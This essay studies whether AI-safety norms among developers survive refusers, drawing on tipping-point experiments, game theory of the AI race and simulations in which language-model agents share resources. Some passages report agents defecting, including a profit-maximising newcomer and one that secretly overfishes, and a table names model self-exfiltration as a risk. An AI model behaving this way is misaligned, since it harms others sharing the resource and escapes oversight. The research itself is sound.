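Open-weight models make a developer's market share a less reliable guide to its technical capability. A developer whose model is a year behind the frontier could still take many customers from the leaders if the model is free and good enough for their work. That developer would threaten a norm that reduces the leaders' sales, such as a long delay before release, more than a norm that applies only to their most advanced research. Other companies can also build on a downloaded model, so open releases may add competitors even while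 the number of companies at the frontier stays the same. If a norm exists to prevent harm that one developer could cause alone, each additional developer makes the norm more likely to fail, however small that developer's market share.

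## How large a committed minority must be to overturn a norm

Some developers may never accept a safety norm, whatever the others do. Researchers call such a group a committed minority, and have tried to measure how large it must be before everyone else adopts its behaviour. The best-known estimate is about 25% of the population, by which two companies out of five would be more than enough. But that estimate comes from an experiment in which nobody could gain by breaking away alone, so it doesn't carry over directly to safety norms.

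### A new name for a face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', and did not know how large their group was. Even so, every group soon settled on a single name.

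Confederates of the researchers then introduced a different name and used it in every round, whatever their partners did. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and by the final round only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other players adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by one person, and only the larger one succeeded.

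Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model in which players use whichever name has worked best with their recent partners. The model fitted the players' behaviour well when it assumed they remembered about 12 partners. If a quarter of partners use the new name, a player will meet an average of three in 12 rounds, too few to make switching worthwhile. But by chance, about one player in 70 will have met seven or more. If only 15% of partners use the new name, this happens to about one player in 1,500. Each player who switches makes the new name more common, so a large enough minority starts a chain reaction. With a smaller minority, a few players switch but soon switch back.

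The threshold is this low because players see only a small sample of their group, in which a minority can look like a majority. A company that could watch all four of its rivals, and cared only about matching them, would switch only once most of them had. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal value. In their model, a larger minority is needed to tip players with longer memories, although the threshold stays well below half even when players remember more than 100 rounds.

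### Norms that people would like to leave

The two names in that experiment were equally good. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied what happens when people come to dislike a norm but nobody wants to be the first to break it. They had 1,020 students play in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, players met a random partner and chose blue or green. Blue paid more at first, so it became the norm. Then green began to pay more for one player after another, until everyone would have been better off if the whole group had switched.

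Players paid a penalty when their partner chose the other colour, and the penalty grew with the number of people in the group who chose that colour. The first players to switch therefore lost the most. Andreoni and colleagues calculated a tipping threshold for each group:

0.5 − 0.5 × (benefit of the better colour / maximum penalty).

If green is worth 4 more than blue and the maximum penalty is 10, the threshold is 30%. Once that many players have switched, the rest gain by following, even if they think their own choice won't influence anyone. The researchers predicted that groups would reach thresholds below about 35% on their own, because some players would risk going first, but that groups with higher thresholds would stay stuck.

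| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| High benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Players choose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of players' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Rewards for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
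| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The predictions were right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. When players could choose the penalty, they set it so high that they could not escape a norm they disliked. They raised it over time, especially after paying large penalties themselves.

A poll did far more to bring about change than faster feedback on what others were doing. Faster feedback reduced attempts to start a change, probably because players quickly saw that most of their group still chose blue. If most AI companies privately thought a testing rule was pointless, a survey that revealed this might end the rule sooner than one company openly breaking it would. Public statements could also help companies leave a race that none of them wanted.

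### Conventions among language models

The necessary share also depends on which behaviour the minority promotes. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of a language model play a similar naming game, with two letters as the possible names. Most populations had 24 agents, and each agent saw only its last few rounds. After a population agreed on one letter, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other.

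The share of committed agents needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter came first. The lowest share, for Llama 3, was one agent in a population of 48, and the highest, for Llama 2, was a majority. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one of the letters without any committed agents.

Agents showed no significant preference between the two letters in their first round, but they reacted differently to the same experiences depending on the letter. After one particular sequence of two failed rounds, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in that sequence, it chose Q 45% of the time. Such differences added up until one letter was much easier to establish and much harder to dislodge. A safety norm might be similarly fragile if developers already leaned towards speed, though these percentages,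 from models released in 2023 and 2024, can't be used to estimate how many companies it would take to overturn the norm.

### When refusing is tempting

A player who uses a new name while everyone else uses the old one loses money in every round, but a developer that skips testing while its rivals test may make money. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated both situations in a population of 10,000. Members copied one another by the same rule as in LaCroix and Mohseni's model, except a committed minority that always cooperated.

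In a coordination game, almost no uncommitted members cooperated until committed cooperators made up about 15% of the population, and above that level all of them did. There was no such jump in a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the social dilemma. Even when half the population was committed to cooperating, few of the others cooperated, because they earned more by exploiting the cooperators.

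These results depend on the details of the model. In a separate calculation for a coordination game with an infinite population, the committed minority had to be about 29% of the population with the same value of λ, which sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With a much lower λ, about 7% was enough, and with a much higher one the calculation showed no tipping point. Thresholds also appeared in the prisoner's dilemma when members copied by a different rule, or when a few members had far more connections than the rest. In the latter case, cooperation rose clearly once the committed share passed 25%.

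Cardillo and Masuda's minority tried to establish cooperation, whereas refusers in the AI industry would undermine it. For a coordination game, we can turn the reasoning around. Let g be what a developer loses by refusing when its rival restrains itself, and l what it loses by restraining itself when its rival refuses. If developers meet at random and choose whatever earns more on average, they abandon restraint when the share of refusers exceeds

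g / (g + l).

| Loss from refusing against restraint (g) | Loss from restraint against refusal (l) | Share of refusers that overturns the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |

The critical-minority formula for the short AI race is a special case of this one. Below the threshold, the other developers do best by keeping the norm, however stubborn the refusers are. When developers see only some of their rivals or copy one another imperfectly, chance can lower the threshold, as it did in the naming experiment.

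In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by refusing when its rival restrains itself, so g is negative and there is no minimum number of refusers. Refusal can spread from a single accident, and restraint can decay even without refusers, as contributions did in Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations. Removing a committed refuser would therefore not save the norm.

Punishment can create a threshold where there was none, because it leaves developers who refuse to follow the norm worse off until there are too many of them to punish. An accepted norm can also create a threshold if, as Bicchieri thinks, it turns the dilemma into a coordination game.

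Cardillo and Masuda also simulated the hawk-dove game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Committed cooperators made everyone else cooperate less, since there were more cooperators to exploit. By the same logic, committed refusers would make the others more careful. Fudenberg and Koh's planning firms behave similarly when the shared danger is very high.

### Dilemma or coordination problem?

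Whether a few stubborn refusers can bring down a safety norm depends on whether a developer would still race if it were certain that all the others were restraining themselves. If it would, the norm needs some outside support to survive at all, but if it would join them, the norm may withstand some refusers.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how the answer could go either way. In their model, two countries try to build AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x of coming first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c for the extra danger. Against a cautious rival, accelerating pays if

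(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

With A at 100, B at 40 and x at 0.2, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which is worth 18. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the danger reduces each country's payoff by less than 18, and a coordination game if it reduces it by more.

Even the coordination game offers little protection here against a country committed to accelerating, because one country's acceleration exposes both to the full danger. The other can't reduce that danger by holding back, so it does better to accelerate as well. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if the danger were greater when both countries accelerated than when only one did.

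The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* asks how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer would prefer restraint. Suppose a developer's rivals have all agreed not to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If it builds one alone, it gains W if the AI works as intended and loses D if it causes a catastrophe. If it doesn't, it gains and loses nothing. Building is then a mistake when the probability of catastrophe exceeds

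W / (W + D).

The limit is 50% if a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. How much a developer fears losing to a rival does not affect the limit, because a developer that is certain the others will hold back cannot lose to them. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But one commenter objects that a company's leader might hope superintelligence would let them live almost forever, which could make winning seem nearly as good as a catastrophe is bad.

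Researchers disagree in the same way about countries. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals might go to war to prevent its development, and losing control of it would threaten even the country that built it. They conclude that countries that want to survive would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts by modelling the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In that model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

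These arguments derive preferences from assumptions about gains and dangers that nobody has measured, but company leaders have stated their preferences more directly. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported slower, more coordinated development in September 2026. Altman said pacing would be well worth its significant costs.

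Such statements fit both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, since in both everyone prefers shared restraint to a race. A better test is what companies give up without waiting for their rivals. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and OpenAI said it would follow. This shows some willingness to go first, but a company can give evaluators access without slowing down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who went further and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards.

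Amodei also wrote that slowing AI progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice relatively little strategic advantage. If so, companies may not be very tempted to refuse to slow down. Yet ABC News describes competition and the pursuit of profit as obstacles to a slowdown. The companies' proposals also depend on mutual cooperation and, to some extent, on government regulation. Companies would want regulation in a prisoner's dilemma, to stop one another from cheating, and might also want it in a coordination game, as reassurance that the others would keep their word.

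Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia reject both descriptions. Zuckerberg argues that every lab already has the incentive and the ability to develop its models safely, and Huang thinks market forces are enough. If they are right, each company does best by being careful whatever its rivals do, so its caution doesn't depend on a shared norm and a developer that refuses to be careful can't undo it.

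Companies may also differ in how they weigh catastrophe against winning. Suppose five companies all put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Four think catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, so by the essay's formula they would hold back if they trusted the others to do so. The fifth thinks catastrophe would be only as bad as winning would be good, so it would build however much it trusted the others to hold back. The other four would then have a selfish reason to keep their norm only if their restraint still reduced the danger enough to justify what they lost to the fifth.

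## What simulations with AI agents show

Researchers can't rerun a race between five real AI companies with and without a refuser, but they can have language models play the companies thousands of times at little expense. They have now tested language models in most of the games described so far. The results depend heavily on the model and the wording of the rules.

### A greedy newcomer in a shared fishery

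In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a limited resource for 12 months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, then sees what the others caught and talks with them. The remaining fish double every month, up to the lake's limit, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. From a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. The agents can agree to catch no more than this, but they cannot enforce the agreement.

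The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, averaged over the fishery and two similar scenarios. Piatti and colleagues then added a refuser to a group of four GPT-4o agents. The four had three months to settle on a norm before the refuser joined. It was instructed to maximise its own profit without concern for the others' welfare.

| | Without the newcomer | With the newcomer |
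|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average survival time | 9.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Average total catch per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality of catches (100 = equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Choices above the sustainable limit | 10.8% | 15.7% |

The newcomer clearly made the group poorer and less equal. Its effect on survival is less certain, because each percentage comes from only 15 runs and the number that lasted fell only from eight to five. These figures also don't show that the original four abandoned their norm. The newcomer made about a fifth of the choices after it joined, so its own overfishing could account for the whole increase in choices above the limit. In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe in detail, the others talked the newcomer into catching less.

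A single agent can also ruin this fishery without changing anybody else's behaviour. If four agents catch 10 tons each from a full lake and the newcomer catches 30, the remaining 30 tons grow back to only 60. If all five try to repeat their catches the next month, they would need 70 tons, so they empty the lake. To keep the lake full, the other four would have to halve their catch to 5 tons each. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) gives a similar example, in which one agent secretly overfishes until the resource collapses.

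Newer models still often fail to keep everyone in the fishery alive. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models in a harder version, where each agent needed 7 units of fish per round to survive. With plenty of fish, groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs. This rose to 75% when agents could propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference. The rules differ too much from those of the 2024 version for the results to show whether models have improved, and Rehm did not add a greedy newcomer.

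These agents were reluctant to expel anyone. Laws that visibly removed a named member made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those laws passed. Rehm then asked models to vote on different versions of one such law. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. AI companies might also find it easier to agree on a penalty before anyone knows who will face it.

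### Defectors among cooperative models

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had different models play a five-player public goods game together. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.32 tokens to every player. When models played only with copies of themselves and could not talk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed something in every round, Grok 3 in 16% of rounds and Qwen Plus in none. The researchers then put the two defectors, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, into mixed groups that could talk but not punish. The last column of the table shows what the contribution rate would be if the defectors never contributed and everyone else always did.

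| Group | Defectors | Decisions to contribute | If only defectors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude, one Qwen | 1 | 99.5% | 80% |
| Five different models, without Qwen | 1 | 99.5% | 80% |
| Five different models, without Grok | 1 | 85.5% | 80% |
| Five different models, with both (four mixes) | 2 | 80.5–90% | 60% |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can contain one defector but not two. But in the third row, cooperation also dropped in a group where Qwen was the only defector. In every group, the defectors' own decisions could explain the whole drop, so these rates aren't evidence that the other models stopped contributing. The rates also don't reflect changes in the size of contributions, because even one token counted as cooperation. The researchers ran each mix only twice.

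When the mixed groups elected a manager who could punish and reward players, the share of decisions to contribute rose to 99–100% in all six five-model mixes. The researchers also credit managers with raising Grok's contribution rate from 16% to 100% in groups of its own copies. But the groups with managers could also talk, unlike the groups they were compared with. Talking alone raised Grok's rate to 95% in another of the researchers' experiments, so it could account for most of the increase.

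### Models and sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, in which participants choose between communities with and without sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round. The table shows some of the results. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding |
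|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models often struggle to cooperate, and o1-mini sometimes wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini at its medium setting never free-rode, so reasoning alone does not determine whether a model cooperates. All of these models are also now old.

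People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Every model did the opposite, even though a reward only moved one token from the giver to the recipient and added nothing to the group's total. A simulation with these models would therefore be a poor guide to how much people would punish a refuser.

Researchers disagree about whether punishment helps models cooperate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had open-weight models play nearly the same game as Fehr and Gächter's students, who contributed more when they could punish. The models' final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine comparable cases when punishment was available, and they fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishing. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also reports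 that punishment reduced cooperation, whether the instructions called it a punishment or a fee. By contrast, *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on collective rewards whose contributions fell from 81% to 31% of the endowment partway through training without punishment, but stayed at 94–97% with it.

The models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* hardly ever retaliated. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next. Fear of retaliation is one of the main obstacles to punishing a real company, so a simulation in which agents rarely retaliate could make enforcement look easier than it is.

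### Which strategies spread

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a population of people who let AI models play for them.

Each of 512 simulated users picks a language model and tells it to act either selfishly or for the common good. The model writes a strategy as a computer program, the programs play one another for 20 rounds, and users tend to copy those who earned more. After 2,000 generations of a public goods game in groups of four, 40% of users still chose the common good and groups achieved 65% of the possible gains. In groups of 64, 11% of users chose the common good and groups achieved 4% of the possible gains.

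Part of this difference comes from the payoffs. Each contribution returned a fixed total of 2, so a contributor got back 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. But cooperation also declined in a game where everyone received the full benefit once half the group contributed, with gains falling from 57% of the maximum in groups of four to 23% in groups of 64.

The outcome also depends on whom the players compare themselves with. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports which models take over when agents must jointly reach a target or risk a loss. With a 90% risk, competition within a single group of six favoured Qwen3-235B, and groups met the target 47% of the time. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took over and groups always met the target. This is probably because the larger population also contains successful groups to copy, as in LaCroix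 and Mohseni's model. Five AI companies in one race look more like the single group than the larger population.

### An AI race between models

*Humans Are More Diverse* comes closest to the question of safety norms among developers. It had language models play the same two-company race as Fernández Domingos and Han's human participants, in which unsafe development was faster but could make the winner lose everything. Each of the seven models raced against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each model chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

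| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but the players behaved differently in ways that averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices in nearly every round when the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, and in almost none when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's share of unsafe choices fell from 100% at the lowest risk level to 54% at the highest, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15% at every level. The researchers also sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's races fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

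A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it hardly helped to predict GPT-5-nano's choices. A simulated industry of Claude Sonnet 5 agents might therefore react strongly to a refuser that GPT-5-nano agents would ignore. The study did not test this directly, because it never put a committed refuser among cautious companies.

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also raced in groups of three to five. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of companies.

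| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

These figures can't isolate the effect of group size, because each added company also makes safety less affordable. In the larger races, companies divide a market worth 4 per round, and each safe company pays 1 for safety. If all are safe, each earns 0.33 per round in a race of three, earns nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 in a race of five. The researchers also ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and had no matching two-company races for comparison.

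### Knowing the rules and using them

A model can give a valid answer in every round without understanding the game, so the researchers questioned a separate, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, about the race.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
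| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

To calculate its expected payoff, a player has to keep track of its earlier moves, because they determine its risk of a setback. Qwen2.5-7B could usually recite the rules but not apply them, so its unsafe choices don't show that it weighed the risk and accepted it. The seven models in the main comparison may well calculate better, but the researchers did not test them on this.

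Models also responded to changes in the instructions that left the game itself the same. In some races, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the model different stories about the game. Unsafe play differed by up to 34 percentage points between stories when P meant safe, but the story made no difference when Q meant safe. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, reversing the order of two actions in the instructions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A researcher who tried only one version of the instructions could mistake its effect for a response to risk or to a rival.

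Instructions about character had an even larger effect. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But Fernández Domingos and Han's participants played much the same whatever their attitude to risk. A simulation that assigns one company a reckless leader may therefore mostly show that the model follows instructions.

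Models may also repeat results from their training data. Bin Tareaf tested this with a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in one version the second player received 40 points for rejecting. Only one of the 12 models in that version rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Another accepted offers of 10 points every time, although rejecting them would have earned it 40.

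Bin Tareaf also compared the models with people in the public goods game. Eight of 11 models matched the human average in the first round, but none matched it in the tenth. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but seven models contributed more at the end than at the start. A simple conditional-cooperator program reproduced the human decline better than ten of the 11 models. This mismatch is a serious problem for research on unravelling, which depends on how behaviour changes over time.

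### Testing rules and predicting companies

Simulations are still useful for finding ways a rule could fail. Bin Tareaf ran more than 9,000 simulations on a single consumer graphics card, while an experiment of that size with people would be slow and expensive. Researchers drafting a safety agreement could have models search for loopholes, or compare a rule that punishes violators at once with one that warns them first. They could then test the most promising versions with people. A failure that appears across several models and wordings deserves attention even if nobody knows how often it would happen in practice.

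A simulation cannot predict whether a particular company would abandon safety testing after a rival did. The company's decision would depend on its finances, investors, legal duties and beliefs about the danger, and a short prompt leaves most of these out. Switching models can also change the result completely. Averaging across models doesn't fix this, because the models are not a random sample of companies.

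The results are more directly useful if companies let AI agents act for them. An agent that buys computing power, negotiates with suppliers or decides which safety tests to run is itself the decision-maker, so it doesn't matter whether it behaves like a human. Researchers would need to test the same model with the instructions and powers it has at work. Willis and colleagues' method makes some of this testing easier, since developers can read an agent's strategy and reject it before use. If several companies relied on the same model, a flaw in how it responded to a refuser could affect all of them at once.

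## When one developer can cause the harm alone

Four careful developers cannot stop a fifth from causing a catastrophe just by staying careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless one has a 20% chance. With five careful developers, the risk that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 5%. If one becomes careless, the risk rises to about 23%, even if the other four keep following the norm.

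The four developers who keep the norm still protect people, because the risk would reach 67% if they all became careless too. But their restraint helps less when the refuser is more dangerous.

### The weakest contributor and the best

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes, as in the public goods game. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. Hirshleifer's example was a low island where each resident builds the dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in wherever the dyke is lowest. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. For example, if several batteries fire at an incoming missile, one hit is enough to destroy it.

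Suppose four companies each spend three months on safety work and a fifth spends none. The total is 12 months, the weakest contribution is zero and the best is three months. The damage the fifth company does therefore varies greatly, depending on whether safety from a given risk is determined by the total, the weakest contribution or the best.

| Outcome | Which developers decide it |
|---|---|
| How many everyday errors and scams involve AI | All of them, roughly in proportion to how much people use their models |
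| Whether anyone can download a model that helps make biological weapons | The least careful developer able to build one |
| Whether a model escapes and copies itself across the internet | The least careful, unless others can contain it |
| Whether a better way to test or control models exists | The most capable, if it shares the method |
| Whether someone finds security flaws before attackers do | The most capable, if others install the repairs |

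Theory predicts the least free-riding for weakest-link goods. An islander who builds a low dyke floods their own land too, so they cannot leave the work to their neighbours. Theory predicts the most free-riding for best-shot goods, because everyone hopes somebody else will do the work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer had players contribute one after another and found strong support for both predictions.

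This is encouraging only if developers agree about the danger. An islander who doesn't believe the sea will rise has no reason to build a dyke, however much the neighbours would lose. Developers who do agree may still give up on restraint if they distrust one another. Suppose restraint costs each company $1 billion, and a single refusal would cause a disaster that costs each of them $9 billion. A company's restraint helps only if all the others do the same. With four other companies, restraint is worthwhile if each of them is at least 58% likely to comply, and with 19 others that minimum rises to 89%.

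One developer's refusal to contribute can't spoil a best-shot good, so one capable company could protect everyone by developing an effective defence. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a powerful state may gain enough from such a good to provide it whatever others do. It also points out that some safety measures require advanced AI or help to advance it. A developer might therefore keep a useful defence to itself to avoid helping its rivals. If the best defences depend on the most capable models, restraint by the leading developers could also delay those defences.

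### One mistaken judgement among many

A developer can cause the harm without being selfish or unusually reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a certain step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each does so if it judges the step worthwhile. Their judgements contain random errors, so the member whose error most favours the step decides for the whole group.

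If each of n developers independently has a chance p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 5%, the risk grows quickly with the number of developers:

| Developers able to take the step | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The risk also builds up over time. If five developers each face ten separate decisions, the chance that at least one makes a harmful choice is 92%. But these figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. Companies that read the same research and use the same evaluators will often make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of a harmful choice in any one decision would stay at 5% however many developers there were, but every developer would make the mistake at once.

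Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also applies when any member of a group can block something good. Suppose a useful safety agreement takes effect only if all five companies sign it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The agreement then has a 23% chance of failing.

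### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone make themselves less likely to do so. They could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but some would still disagree, and some information is too dangerous to share.

Each developer can also allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic member of the group. In one example from the paper, the values of possible steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in people's estimates. If four people each act whenever their estimate is above zero, at least one of them will take a step with a true value of −1 about half the time. They do best on average by acting only when their estimate is above 1. The chance that someone takes this harmful step then falls to 9%, while the chance that someone takes a step with a true value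 of +1 is still 94%.

Developers could also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. If five developers voted, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful step, a majority would approve it about 0.1% of the time. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The suspension lasted until a conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines.

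Deciding who should vote is hard. If only those able to take the step can vote, a company that stopped building dangerous systems because it thought them a bad idea loses its vote. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair to those who will accept the outcome, but excluding it doesn't stop it from going ahead. The main limit of all these remedies is that they help developers that admit they could be wrong but don't stop one that is sure it is right.

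Others object to the principle itself. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their peers have often brought progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would probably have disagreed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may simply be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse pushed them in the right direction. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects more narrowly that the curse doesn't affect all decision-makers alike, because rational ones take their own fallibility into account.

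The historical objection is weaker for irreversible steps. A society can benefit from many independent experiments if it can abandon the failures, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Conformity can be dangerous too, because a vote will approve the harmful step if most developers underestimate the risk.

### Losing everything if a target is missed

In a race, a disaster that would hurt every developer equally may not deter any of them, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also argues. But a developer that thinks its own restraint could prevent the disaster has a reason to hold back.

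Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested how people behave in that situation in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. They formed 30 groups of six students and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing it all.

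| Risk of loss if the group missed the target | Groups that reached it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

Reaching the target required an average of €20 per player. At a risk of 10%, players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 each, so missing the target made financial sense. At 90%, they could expect to keep only €4 each, yet half of the groups still missed the target.

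One player who paid nothing could not make these groups fail alone, because the other five could still reach the target by paying €24 each and would each keep €16. AI developers can compensate in this way for a developer who refuses to take precautions only if their extra caution reduces the danger that developer creates. Extra testing of their own models would not make that developer's model any safer.

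The students also knew exactly how much they needed to contribute. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied this in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), where groups of ten tried to avoid a shared loss by contributing chips. Most groups succeeded when they knew they needed 150 chips, but cooperation collapsed when the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less.

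A known target can make one player's contribution decisive. If a group has 149 chips and needs 150, one more chip prevents the loss for everyone. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, another chip reduces the risk by only about one percentage point. For a player who stands to lose €15, that reduction is worth about 15 cents, less than the €1 the chip is worth. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation returned when they narrowed the range enough. Nobody knows how much safety testing would prevent an AI catastrophe, so developers are more like the players with an uncertain target.

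### Why high risk and small groups help

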